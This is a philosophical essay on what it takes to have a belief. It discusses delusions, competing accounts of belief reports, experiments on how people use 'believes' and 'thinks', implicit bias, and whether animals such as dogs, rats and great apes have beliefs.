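People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. According to one influential proposal, they recognise the face but don't have the emotional response that familiar people normally produce. That makes the delusion easier to understand but hardly reasonable, since a brain injury would explain the missing feeling far better than an abduction. The missing response can't be the whole explanation, because some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack it and never develop the delusion. Many researchers therefore think that Capgras patients also have a fault in how they form or evaluate beliefs.

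Some patients are hostile to the supposed impostor. But many live calmly with this person, even sharing a bed, and don't call the police or worry about what happened to the real spouse.

Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, distinguishes two explanations for this kind of inaction. The first is that someone is disposed to act on a belief but something holds her back. If you know about a friend's surprise party, you keep quiet in front of him, but you still believe that there will be a party. Similarly, a patient might not call the police because he expects them to laugh at him. The second is that he has no inclination to look for his wife at all. It is often hard to tell which is true of a particular patient. The psychologists Tony Stone and Andy Young describe the delusion as an island of irrationality in a sea of rationality. If it is cut off in this way from the patient's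 other thoughts and plans, we should expect it to have little effect on what he does.

Lisa Bortolotti argued in a 2010 book that delusions are beliefs. Patients assert them sincerely, sometimes defend them or act on them, and draw conclusions from them. One patient with *Cotard delusion*, the conviction that one is dead, was visiting South Africa and reasoned that since he was dead and it was hot, he must be in hell. Bortolotti points out that superstitions and racial prejudices also resist evidence, but we still call them beliefs. She concludes that we should give up the idea that beliefs must be rational.

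Smithies and colleagues think that Bortolotti gives up less than she says, because her argument counts against a strict requirement of rationality but relies on a lenient one. On her account, a belief must be connected with the person's other mental states, be sensitive to evidence and show itself in behaviour. But its effects must also make at least a little sense, given what the person is supposed to believe. If the thought that his wife was an impostor only ever made a man whistle, that effect on his behaviour would not make the thought any more like a belief.

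Tumulty accepts the comparison between delusions and everyday irrationality but draws a different conclusion. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, which she adopts, many deluded people match the believer's stereotype only in part, and so do many people with ordinary irrational convictions. She says they are all in between believing and not believing. We needn't attribute some other attitude to them, just as we needn't name another song when someone sings "Tea for Two" badly. A therapist may still say that a patient believes his wife is an impostor, as long as her listeners won't expect him to do everything such a believer would.

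Tumulty thinks it matters a great deal whether someone responds to challenges. She cites a study in which an interviewer presented deluded patients with a fact that seemed to conflict with their delusion. The fact was ignored by 9 of the 33 patients who sometimes acted on their delusions, and by 45 of the 56 who did not. This is some evidence that the behaviors we expect of a believer tend to occur together, and that patients who don't act on their delusions are further from believing them. But the study covered many kinds of delusion, so it can't show how Capgras patients who don't act on their delusion would respond.

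Smithies and colleagues object that we normally take a person's sincere and steady assertion to settle what he believes. They think this is because sincere assertion expresses a feeling of conviction, and being disposed to feel convinced is enough for belief. But we also rely on assertion because people usually act on what they sincerely say. When a man says that his wife has been abducted and then asks the supposed impostor what is for dinner, we lose part of our reason for taking his word.

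We therefore can't use inactive patients to settle whether belief requires local coherence. If they believe what they say, then belief doesn't require it, but someone who thinks belief does require it will deny that the patients fully believe what they say. The students with the cards are a better test, because hardly anyone would deny that they believed what they said.

### Does understandability exclude anything?

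Dennett tells of a man in a bar who telephoned a biologist to settle a bet. "Are rabbits birds?" he asked. When the biologist said no, the man said "Damn!" and hung up. Dennett says it would take "a bit of a story" to persuade us that the man really believed rabbits were birds.

Understandability can rule out an ascription only if no story would make sense of it, and some ascriptions have no such story. Suppose we interpret Rosa's umbrella-carrying by saying that she believes grey skies mean dry weather but always acts as if they mean rain. This interpretation fits everything she does, but understandability rules it out because nothing in an ordinary life would teach her that belief or explain why she always acted against it.

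Stich's own view is similar. He thinks that when we ascribe beliefs, we presuppose that the person is like us in relevant ways, so we can comfortably describe errors we can imagine making. This explains why a blatant contradiction makes us suspect we have misunderstood someone, whereas a wrong answer about the cards does not. But people differ in what they can imagine. A psychiatrist who has met many Capgras patients may find their delusion easier to imagine than their neighbours do. It would be odd if the patients therefore had a belief relative to her but not relative to the neighbours, though Curry might accept this. It is better to ask what someone who knew enough about the patient could understand.

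Even so, requiring a belief to be understandable is too strict if this concerns only how the belief arose. Suppose a surgeon stimulates a man's brain, and he becomes convinced that Winnipeg is made of glass. Nothing he has seen or heard explains this. But he warns his friends, cancels a trip there, and wonders how the buildings survive the hail. Surely he believes it. If surgeons could produce such convictions, we would have to say that a belief can make sense through its effects instead of its origin. To refute the weaker requirement that a belief make sense in at least one of these ways, someone would have to find a belief that made sense in neither.

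Smithies and colleagues imagine a man with "super-Capgras", who is disposed to feel utterly convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, though the feeling has no intelligible basis and plays no sensible part in his reasoning, actions or speech. They then imagine a man all of whose beliefs are like this, and finally a whole species of such people. They argue that these cases differ from actual delusions only in degree, so it would be arbitrary to say that belief stops at some point along the way. But a series of small steps can still lead from a clear case of something to a clear case of its absence, as when a path gradually fades until there is no path.

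It is also unclear what would make the man's feeling a conviction about his wife rather than the weather. Smithies and colleagues suggest that what the feeling is like might help determine what it is about, perhaps together with its causal connections to the world, but they leave a theory of this for later. Without one, they haven't answered the argument that a belief gets its content partly from its sensible connections with other things.

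If scientists identified the brain state that underlies this conviction in ordinary Capgras patients, and then found it in a man in whom it did nothing, Lewis's later theory would allow us to say that he had the belief, because of what the state does in other people. That would refute the requirement that each person's beliefs make sense in that person, but not the requirement that they make sense in most members of the species. In a species where no such state ever played a sensible role, scientists would have no normal cases for comparison, and it is hard to see what finding could show that its members believed anything.

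## Do differences between belief reports show differences in belief?

Two people who know someone equally well may still disagree about what she believes. On Curry's *relativist reading*, both can be right because her beliefs themselves vary from one ascriber to another. On the *linguistic reading*, her state of mind stays the same, and the ascribers use the words "she believes" to describe it in different ways. Similarly, a pub may be close for someone with a car and far away for someone on crutches, although its location is the same for both.

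Some differences between reports are clearly linguistic. In *Saving belief from (internalist) epistemology*, Morton imagines a speaker who says "Susanna believes that my grandmother is the deepest philosopher since Aristotle." Susanna may not speak English, may not know that the woman is related to the speaker, and may never have compared her with Aristotle. The speaker has described the woman in terms that he and his audience understand. A neighbour might say instead that Susanna has a very high opinion of the old lady at number 12, and nobody would conclude that Susanna's belief had changed.

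It is harder to see how two observers could both be right if one says that a person believes something and the other denies it, while the person's mind stays the same.

### Alice, Mrs T and the red button

Stich offers an explanation in *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of a book he published in 1983. He thinks that someone who says "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury" is doing two things. He is ascribing a belief to Andrea, and he is also performing a tiny play, in which he utters the words "lead floats on mercury" as if he meant them. He is claiming that Andrea is in a state like the one that would normally make him say those words in earnest. Roughly:

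When *A* says "*S* believes that *p*", the report is true if and only if *S* is in a belief state similar to the one that would lead *A* to say "*p*" sincerely.

Two beliefs can be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs their holders have, or in what they are about. Stich thinks context determines how much each kind matters, as it does in other comparisons. In 1983, someone discussing climate would have said the Soviet Union was more like Canada than Cuba, but someone discussing politics would have said it was more like Cuba.

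Suppose the producers of a quiz show want little Alice to win a small prize but not the big one. One suggests asking her what *E* equals in Einstein's famous equation. "No," says the other, who has interviewed her, "she knows that *E* = *mc*²." This sounds right, because the producers care only about what Alice will say. But if we needed somebody to solve a problem in physics, we would deny that Alice believed this, since she knows almost nothing about energy, mass or light.

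Stich's other main example is Mrs T, who is gradually losing her memory. She can still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she has lost so many related beliefs that we hesitate to say she believes it. Suppose experimenters show her someone she loves, who seems to be receiving painful electric shocks. They tell her she can stop the shocks by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated, or the green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. We can hardly avoid saying that she does so because she believes McKinley was assassinated.

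Mrs T's state of mind could be the same in both conversations. We first compare her belief with ours by its surroundings, which are very different, and then by its effect on her choice of button, which is the same. The person making the report supplies a standard of comparison, as a man buying a coat for his brother does when he tells the shop assistant, "He's about my size", but the brother's size doesn't depend on who describes it.

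A belief-first philosopher could therefore accept Stich's account of belief reports, but at a price. If the account is right, there may be no answer to whether Mrs T *really* believes that McKinley was assassinated, apart from the various ways in which her state resembles ours. Her state stays fixed, with all its causes and effects, but it doesn't have a single correct label. Fodor wanted beliefs to have determinate contents, so he could not be happy with this. (Stich was not trying to defend belief. He wanted to describe the everyday concept accurately before asking whether anything in the head answers to it.)

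### Agreeing on a standard

Adam Morton holds that we fine-tune what we mean by "believe" from one situation to the next, so that our reports suit what we are trying to do together. People need to be intelligible to one another, so ascribers and believers usually come to use the word in matching ways. They also coordinate on which things, real or imaginary, they take one another's beliefs to be about.

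Suppose Hugo is keeping watch at a campsite and glimpses a grey shape among the trees. If the campers are deciding whether to call the children in, a hunch is enough for them to say "Hugo thinks there's a wolf," and for Hugo to say "I think there's a wolf." If a farmer is deciding whether to shoot, the same hunch is not enough, and Hugo will tell him, "I don't believe it's a wolf. It could be a dog." Hugo is equally confident in both conversations. Trouble would arise only if he used the campers' standard with the farmer, who might then shoot a dog.

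This is a kind of intelligibility constraint on how people use a word. It gives ascribers a reason to agree on what counts as believing, without implying that their agreement gives Hugo any beliefs.

Morton also considers a more radical idea, which he attributes to Christopher Gauker, that we should explain ascriptions first and beliefs second. On this approach, when Alfonso says that Barbara believes there is a bird on the branch, he is reporting a bird on her behalf. To a first approximation, his report is true only if Barbara would make the same report herself, so its truth still depends on facts about her. Morton is unsure whether this approach is better than one that starts from knowledge and treats belief as an attempt at it.

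### What Mary believes about 2 + 2

Linguists have asked what makes a belief report true. In an influential 1962 theory, Jaakko Hintikka proposed that someone believes that *p* if *p* is true in every possible world that fits all her beliefs. This theory gives the wrong result for people who make mistakes in arithmetic. *Belief or consequences* (Tancredi and Sharvit 2022) describes Mary, who writes in a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. No possible world fits those beliefs, so any proposition is trivially true in every world that does. Hintikka's theory therefore implies that Mary believes every proposition, including ones about imaginary numbers, which she has never heard of.

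On their own theory, a report need not state any belief that Mary has. It is enough that the proposition it mentions can be inferred from one. More exactly, "Mary believes that *p*" is true, as judged by a given person, if that person takes Mary to have beliefs from which he could infer *p*, were he to accept them for the sake of argument. He may use his own beliefs as extra premises. Two reports that look incompatible then both come out true:

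| Report | From Mary's test | Further premise | Whose premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | The judge's |
| Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 | 1 + 4 = 7 | Mary's |

The theory has to restrict which inferences count, since otherwise a judge could credit Mary with every truth he happened to know.

Tancredi and Sharvit also describe Hal, who thinks that "prime" applies to any number one less than a cube. Since 26 = 3³ − 1, he says that 26 is prime. We can truly say, "Hal believes 26 is prime, but he does not believe 26 is *prime*," using the word first in his sense and then in ours. Someone who heard only half of this sentence might think we disagreed about what Hal believes with someone who heard only the other half.

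So the truth of a report can depend on who judges it, even if nothing about the believer does. The theory starts from beliefs Mary is supposed to have already and adds an account of how other people may report them. That suits a belief-first philosopher, but it also means the theory can't settle whether someone has the underlying belief, which is what Curry's priest and deacon disagree about.

### "Thinks" and "believes"

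Perhaps such disputes arise because "believe" has more than one everyday meaning. Westra, in *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, argues that people use two concepts of belief. They use the *epistemic* concept to track what someone takes to be true, such as where she left a marble. If she looks for the marble somewhere unexpected, they conclude that they were wrong about what she believed. They use the *symbolic* concept for beliefs that signal who someone is and which group she belongs to. If a member of a political movement admits to doubting its central claim, the other members may accuse her of disloyalty.

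Some of the evidence comes from the choice between "thinks" and "believes". In an experiment by Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues, people read about a woman who always refused aspirin. In one version she had tried it many times without success, and in the other her church taught that prayer, rather than medicine, cures the sick. Participants then chose whether to say that she "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. They chose "thinks" 62 per cent of the time in matter-of-fact stories like the first, and "believes" 74 per cent of the time in religious ones. Later work found a broadly similar difference in most of the five languages studied, though the difference was weaker in Ghana.

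Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, ran three studies with a total of 1,843 American adults to test whether the contrast extends beyond religion. In one story, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole from a charity. Some participants read that Adam doubted it because it didn't fit what he knew of John, and that he would change his mind given strong evidence. Others read that he doubted it out of loyalty and would find it hard to accept John's guilt whatever the evidence. In both versions, Adam holds that John did not steal the money.

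The odds that participants preferred "believes" to "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high in stories about loyalty, faith and similar commitments as in matching stories about evidence. The odds that they said the character had "decided to believe" rather than "decided whether to believe" were about 2.7 times as high in the commitment stories. Participants' ratings of the character's certainty did not differ significantly between the two versions, and controlling for certainty changed the results little.

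The word also affected what people expected someone to do. In the third study, two characters agreed about something, such as whether there is alien life on earth, but one said "I believe" and the other "I think". Participants guessed which of them had later taken a certain action. They tended to choose the one who said "I believe", probably because that person sounded surer. This tendency was weaker for actions that would be useful only if the belief were true, such as anonymously donating $1,000 towards defence against aliens, than for public gestures, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts.

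These effects are fairly small, and Vesga and colleagues acknowledge that their studies were not designed to rule out the possibility that there is only one kind of belief, which loyalty sometimes distorts. Still, the results make a linguistic explanation of the parish dispute more plausible. The priest, who points to his parishioner's part in church life, may be ascribing a symbolic belief to her, while the deacon, who points to her doubts, is denying that she has an epistemic one.

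Wesley Buckwalter, David Rose and John Turri draw a similar distinction in *Belief through Thick and Thin* (2013). A *thin* belief is just taking something to be true, while a *thick* belief involves more, such as caring about it or acting on it. They describe Michael, who knows all the reasons a bill to help the poor is important but doesn't support it when he has the chance. They expect readers to be torn over whether he believes that the bill is important. Westra reports that they also told people about Karen, a student whose parents had taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She can give the right answers in physics but has never really accepted them. When the question was whether "on some level" she *thinks* a fact is true, people were less likely to say that someone like Karen knew it without believing it.

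In these experiments, people's verdicts changed when the researchers changed the story or the question. This is good evidence that "belief" covers several things, but it is not evidence that one person's attitude is a belief relative to some ascribers and not to others.

### The chairman's forecast

Other experiments test whether an ascriber's moral opinions affect what she takes someone to believe. They began with a story by Joshua Knobe. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and tells him to go ahead. In a second version, the programme will *help* the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent. Knobe found that 82 per cent of people thought the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent thought he helped it intentionally.

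James Beebe later found a similar asymmetry for belief. People were more willing to say that the chairman believed the programme would harm the environment than that he believed it would help, although the same colleague had given him both forecasts in almost the same words. In Beebe's first experiment, the gap appeared in three of four such stories.

The asymmetry may not show that people's moral judgements help to determine what the chairman believes. Alfano, Beebe and Brian Robinson argue in *The centrality of belief and reflection in Knobe-Effect cases* that the asymmetry is rational. People have more reason to think about what they are doing when they break a rule, because others may punish them. A chairman who is about to damage the environment is therefore more likely to take in the forecast. If so, people ascribe different beliefs in the two stories because the two chairmen probably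 do have different beliefs.

In five experiments with 1,980 participants, reported in *Perspective and Epistemic State Ascriptions*, Kneer (2017) kept the facts the same but had some people judge a character from outside and others imagine being that character. To help the second group imagine being the chairman, Kneer had them make a few business decisions first. Imagining the character's perspective changed how readily participants ascribed beliefs and how much those ascriptions differed between good and bad outcomes. It made no detectable difference to whether they ascribed knowledge. Kneer suggests that this is because we have special authority about our own beliefs, but not about whether those beliefs amount to knowledge.

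This result is closer to what a relativist needs, since different ascribers reached different verdicts about the same events. But someone who imagines being the chairman may fill in the story differently from an outside observer, perhaps by asking how much attention she would have paid to the forecast. Even if she doesn't, the experiment cannot show that both are right.

The same gap affects the broader evidence for diversity that Curry relies on. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith compare learning to read minds to learning to read print, a skill that people learn from others and that varies across cultures. Shannon Spaulding argues that people who watch the same conversation often interpret it differently because their stereotypes and aims differ. Both ideas help explain why people disagree about what someone believes. But stereotypes are a well-known source of mistakes, and disagreement alone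 doesn't show that more than one interpretation is correct.

### Is Juliet a believer?

In a well-known example from the literature on belief, Juliet is a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that people of all races are equally intelligent. In the version told in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior* (Tumulty, 2014), she also works with a diversity training group. Yet she is more surprised when a student of colour asks a sophisticated question than when a white student does, and she tries harder to find a good idea in bad writing when the student is white. A new student who belongs to a racial minority asks an older one whether Juliet is one of those professors who think the white kids are smarter. What should the older student say?

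Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent. She attributes Juliet's reactions to a different kind of state, *alief*, an automatic association that can produce behaviour without any judgement about what is true. When Juliet meets a student of colour, she automatically associates the student with something like "not smart, don't take seriously", although she would reject this if she considered it. Schwitzgebel counts Juliet as another in-between case, in which it is neither true nor false that she believes the races are equally intelligent. Other philosophers say that she has two contradictory beliefs, or that her behaviour reveals a racist belief and her speeches need some other explanation.

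Gendler and Schwitzgebel agree about what Juliet says, how she marks essays, and what surprises her. They may differ over what produces her reactions. If Gendler is right, we might expect a single association to produce many of them and to weaken more with practice than with argument, which psychologists could test. But Schwitzgebel could accept that result, because his view that Juliet is in between believing and not believing is compatible with almost any explanation of how she came to be in that state.

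Suppose psychologists find the association. Gendler and Schwitzgebel would then agree about everything that goes on in Juliet, but Gendler would still say that she believes in equality, and Schwitzgebel that she doesn't quite. Their remaining disagreement would be about the word "believes". People who side with Gendler usually want to reserve the word for states that depend on our assessment of the truth, so that we would give them up if we saw good evidence against them. Schwitzgebel thinks a belief should show itself in everything a person does, not just in what she says. The choice depends on whether the connection to evidence or the connection to behavior matters more to us, and studying Juliet more closely won't settle that.

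Some philosophers think there is a deeper reason to side with her words. One argument is that beliefs are intelligent states, and only states involved in speech and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to qualify. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* rejects this argument.

Tumulty defends Schwitzgebel's side with an example about forgetting. Frances knows that her close friend Harry was born on 13 April and that he cares a lot about birthdays, but she is overworked and the day passes without her noticing. If we say that she didn't believe it was his birthday, we make her too much like a new colleague who never knew the date. If we say that she did believe it, Tumulty thinks we must add some conflicting state to explain why she did nothing, such as a judgement that Harry isn't important. But sometimes people just forget. It is better to say that Frances was not fully in the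 state of believing it.

This argument is less persuasive than it looks, because a representationalist can say that Frances, like the man who forgot that the bridge was closed, had stored the date but failed to retrieve it. Overwork explains the failure without any further attitude to Harry. Juliet's case is harder to explain this way, since her view about equality is often on her mind when she teaches.

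Schwitzgebel would let the older student answer yes. The new student wants to know how comfortable she will be in Juliet's class, and she won't take the answer to mean that Juliet avoids civil rights groups. It would be just as reasonable to tell a colleague looking for someone to defend racial equality in a debate that Juliet believes in it. Stich would add that each speaker is comparing Juliet with a different kind of believer, or in a different respect. The new student and the colleague could both hear the whole story and find nothing to argue about, even though the two reports sound contradictory.

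### What would support relativism?

If ascribers disagree because they use "believes" in different ways, the disagreement should disappear when we ask about each use separately. We could ask people whether Juliet sincerely holds that the races are equal, and then whether she reliably treats her students as equals. If they all answered yes to the first question and no to the second, we wouldn't need relativism to explain their disagreement about what she believes.

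It would be more interesting if two ascribers still gave opposite answers when they knew the same facts, wanted to know the same thing about the person, and accepted the same explanation of what "believes" is to mean. None of these experiments was designed to find such a pair. Even if an experiment found one, we would have to rule out that one ascriber was mistaken, or that the person was a borderline case about whom neither should have been so definite.

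How people treat their own past reports would also be evidence. Suppose the deacon comes to share the priest's view of faith. If he had only been using the word differently, he should say, "I meant something else." If he instead says, "I was wrong, she believed it all along," the linguistic reading looks less plausible. That response would fit MacFarlane's kind of relativism, but not Curry's, on which the deacon was right the first time. It would also fit the view that the deacon had simply been wrong.

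Curry therefore needs more than evidence about how people talk. On the linguistic reading, each man's model picks out a pattern of dispositions that the parishioner either has or lacks, regardless of who is asking. However much belief reports varied, they would fit both this reading and Curry's claim that no pattern is a belief until somebody has a model of it.

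## Animals: belief without language

In 1972 the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat ran towards an oak, swerved at the last moment and went up a nearby maple. The dog didn't see it swerve. He stopped at the oak, pawed the trunk and barked up into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would rightly say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

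This looks like an ordinary false belief, and ascribing it makes sense of what the dog does. But he can't tell us what he thinks, and he may have no idea that anyone has thoughts. The basic idea of interpretationism doesn't exclude him, because others can interpret a creature that can't interpret them. Davidson therefore needed further arguments to deny that the dog had a belief. He gave two, in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982).

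### What a dog knows about trees

The first argument relies on holism. Davidson says the oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, yet it hardly makes sense to ask whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. We might reply that we only meant, of that particular tree, that the dog thinks the cat is up it. Davidson answers that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that trees grow, need water and have leaves. None of these is essential, but without many of them we have no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, quote Davidson's claim that there must be "endless true beliefs" about a thing before anyone can have a belief about it.

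Requiring "endless" related beliefs is too strong. Starzak and Newen give the example of a three-year-old who believes that uncle Bob is coming tomorrow. She can't say what an uncle is, but she starts painting him a picture, and we ascribe the belief to her while allowing for how little a three-year-old understands. The dog also behaves as if he knew that trees stay where they are, that cats climb them, and that he can't. Davidson thought that only creatures with language behave in complex enough ways to justify ascribing a whole network of beliefs, but he didn't specify how large the network must be. If belief fades gradually as the network gets thinner, his argument shows that the dog's belief is less definite than ours, not that he has none. Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, similarly finds that holism helps to show how far thought depends on language, but doesn't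 rule out simple thoughts in animals.

### The missing coin

Davidson preferred his second argument:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.
3. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson supports the first premise with an example about surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. He is surprised because he notices that his belief was false, and to notice this is to have a belief about a belief. He thought that nothing could have beliefs unless it was capable of this kind of surprise.

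But a dog who digs where he buried a bone and finds nothing may sniff around and try another spot. Like the toddler who looks for her toy behind the sofa, he needs an expectation, but he doesn't have to think about that expectation. Davidson could say that this isn't real surprise, but then it would be doubtful that every believer has to be capable of real surprise.

The second premise depends on Davidson's view that creatures learn the difference between how things seem and how they are only by communicating. Whether this is plausible depends on what it takes to have the concept of belief. Psychologists usually test for it by asking a child where a mistaken person will look for something, and children generally pass only after the age of four. If Davidson's argument requires that much, then three-year-olds who can already talk have no beliefs. If it requires only some sense that the world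 may differ from what one expected, three-year-olds qualify, but dogs may too. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers both readings and an intermediate one, on which a creature must be able to ascribe mental states of some kind. She argues against Davidson on all three, partly from evidence about child development.

Marcus, in *'Belief' and Belief*, defends a milder view. He accepts that animals have beliefs but thinks the word refers to a different kind of state in them, much as a toy rat has a tail in a different sense from a live one, even if the toy's tail came from a real rat. Human believers understand that their beliefs ought to be true, and can doubt whether their evidence is good enough. Suppose Fido won't fetch a bone from a yard where a rottweiler lives. Marcus thinks it would be a mistake to say that Fido believes the bone is there but isn't sure, because in a dog we can't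 distinguish reluctance due to doubt about the evidence from reluctance due to fear.

### Are we only short of words?

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, raised a different problem. Suppose we say that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard. Fido doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, or most of the other things we believe about bones. Any English sentence we choose will express concepts that differ from his. Stich concluded that the question of whether animals have beliefs is moot. More facts about animals would not settle it, because the problem is whether our concept of belief applies to them.

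Starzak and Newen read Stich as allowing that animals may have beliefs, though we could never say what they are. Our inability to say would show only that we lack the words. English has no words for most of what dogs smell, but nobody infers that dogs can't smell. Similarly, Fido may have a state that takes him to a spot in the yard when he is hungry and makes him guard it when another dog comes by, even if no English sentence exactly captures that state. A belief-first philosopher can easily accept this, but it is harder for someone who thinks beliefs are whatever an interpreter would ascribe, because no interpreter could state this one.

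However, we rarely need an exact translation. In an example that Starzak and Newen take from Schwitzgebel, little Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother says he thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy may not know that the teacher is Mexican, but the report still explains his tears. Stich's later view, that a belief report compares someone's state with ours in whatever respect matters at the time, also lets us ascribe beliefs to Fido. His state is similar enough to ours for predicting where he will dig, but not for discussing anatomy.

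### What a lone monkey does

In a 1983 paper, Dennett discussed the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. When a vervet he calls Tom gives the leopard call, the others run up trees. The call may be merely part of Tom's reaction to leopards, or Tom may want another monkey, Sam, to run up a tree. On a more ambitious interpretation, Tom wants Sam to *believe* there is a leopard.

Dennett recommended trying such interpretations to see what each predicts. If the call is just a reaction, Tom should make it even when he is alone. The primatologist Robert Seyfarth told Dennett that a male travelling alone between groups climbs a tree silently when he sees a leopard. The male's silence counts against the simplest interpretation, although the presence of other monkeys might just be part of what triggers the call. Seyfarth also described a vervet on the losing side of a fight who gave the leopard call when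 there was no leopard, sending both sides into the trees. A single incident could easily be a coincidence, and Dennett regarded such stories as suggestions for experiments.

On Dennett's view, if ascribing beliefs to Tom gives the best predictions, then Tom has those beliefs. He doesn't need language, and he needs to be an interpreter himself only if the best interpretation of him includes thoughts about what Sam believes.

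Starzak and Newen also think the intentional stance is useful for picking out animals worth studying, but they want to know what goes on inside the animal. A vervet that sees a leopard responds rather rigidly with one kind of escape, but it can use what it knows about social relations in many different ways. By Starzak and Newen's standard, vervets come closer to having beliefs about one another than about leopards.

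### A parrot and a maze

Representationalists can extend Fodor's argument about John and Mary to animals. Irene Pepperberg's grey parrot Alex could classify an object as one of five colours, one of four shapes and one of three materials. That allows 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations from 12 elements, which suggests that his representations had parts he could recombine. They need not have been much like sentences, since this ability doesn't require an equivalent of "not" or "if". Alex had also learned English words, so he is not the best example of thought without language. Other philosophers, including Elisabeth Camp and José Luis Bermúdez, suggest that some animals think with something like maps or images.

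Starzak and Newen do not insist on any particular format. They propose three criteria for ascribing beliefs to an animal:

- It has information that is not tied to a single response, and that it can combine with other information and with different desires.
- This information has parts, which may stand for objects, places or properties.
- The animal takes in new information, sorts it, and corrects what it has in the light of new evidence.

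When a predator comes near its nest, the piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away. It can learn that a particular person is harmless, but it uses what it learns only to decide when to put on this performance.

Rats do better. In an eight-arm maze, they can learn that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means chocolate in arm 7 at midday. To do this, a rat has to combine a kind of food, a place and a time, which meets the second criterion. It adjusts its expectations according to what it finds in the morning, which meets the third. Rats can also learn to treat one maze as two sets of three arms and ignore the remaining two, so they can reorganise what they have learned. Starzak and Newen conclude that a rat believes, in a basic way, that there will be chocolate in arm 7.

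Starzak and Newen reply to the objection that this is just a habit by arguing that the rat's representation of the food is partly independent of any fixed routine. Another test would be to let the rats eat chocolate until they were sick of it. A rat that went to arm 7 from habit would probably still go there at midday, while one that expected chocolate should lose interest at once. Starzak and Newen's criteria allow for degrees, so the result wouldn't have to be a simple yes or no.

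### King Kong and the haystacks

Experiments with great apes bear more directly on Davidson's claim that only creatures with language have the concept of belief. For *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tracked the eye movements of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while the apes watched films of a man quarrelling with "King Kong", a person in an ape costume. In one film, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks. In the other, he hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes. The man missed part of what happened, then came back to search. He approached midway between the two hiding places so that his path gave no clue about which he would choose, and the researchers recorded where each ape looked first.

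Each ape saw one of two versions. With the stone, they went like this:

| What the man sees | What happens while he is away | Where he should expect the stone |
|---|---|---|
| King Kong puts it in box A, then moves it to box B | King Kong takes it away | Box B |
| King Kong puts it in box A | King Kong moves it to box B, then takes it away | Box A |

An ape that always looked at the first box to hold the stone would be wrong in the first version, and one that always looked at the last box to hold it would be wrong in the second.

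With the haystacks, 30 of 40 apes looked at one of the two hiding places, and 20 of these looked first at the one where the man would expect to find King Kong. With the boxes, 22 of 30 apes looked at either box, and 17 of these looked first at the correct one. If apes looked at random, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about one time in sixty. For the 29 apes who took part in both experiments, the combined result would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

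Cecilia Heyes suggested that the apes weren't thinking about the man, and that his bright green shirt might have reminded them of the box that held the stone when they last saw the shirt. To test this, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, replaced the man with a green semicircle and King Kong with a grey triangle. Only 22 of 43 apes now looked at either box, and 14 of them looked first at the "correct" one, which could easily be chance. They also didn't look at it for significantly longer than at the other box. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but not decisively, because 14 out of 22 is not very different from the original 17 out of 22.

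A second rival explanation is that apes follow a rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), tried to rule this out with two barriers that looked the same from a distance. One was opaque, but an ape standing close to the other could see through it. Each ape got to know one barrier, then watched a film in which the man hid behind one that looked the same while King Kong moved the object and took it away. An ape who had seen through the barrier should realise that the man could see everything.

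The two groups did not differ in where they looked first, which was the main measure in 2016. They did differ in how long they looked at each box. The researchers gave each ape a score:

(time on the original box − time on the other box) ÷ total time on both

An ape that looked at the original box for three seconds and the other for one would score 0.5. Apes that had found the barrier opaque favoured the original box, while those that had seen through it favoured neither. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in thirty. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, so the evidence is modest. The result is still hard to explain by a rule about other people's behaviour, because the apes had never seen anyone else use the barrier. But they might have learned which things block a line of sight and applied that to the man without thinking about what he believed.

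The method may also be unreliable. The researchers adapted it from a 2007 study of human infants that reported data from only 20 children, according to *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. Infants have since failed similar tests in larger replications. Kano, Call and Krupenye, in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests* (2020), reply that results with apes and monkeys have held up better, perhaps because the films shown to them are more exciting. They also cite an experiment in which apes distinguished true from false beliefs when they had a chance to help someone.

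Monkeys have done worse on tests that measure surprise by how long they look at an outcome. In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, Royka, Horschler and colleagues tested 419 rhesus monkeys with an apple and three boxes, one of which never held the apple. When a person had missed the apple's last move, the monkeys looked no longer when he reached into that irrelevant box than when he reached into either of the others. When he had seen every move, they looked longer when he reached into the irrelevant box. The monkeys seem to have had an expectation about where the person would reach when he knew where the apple was, but no particular expectation when he was mistaken.

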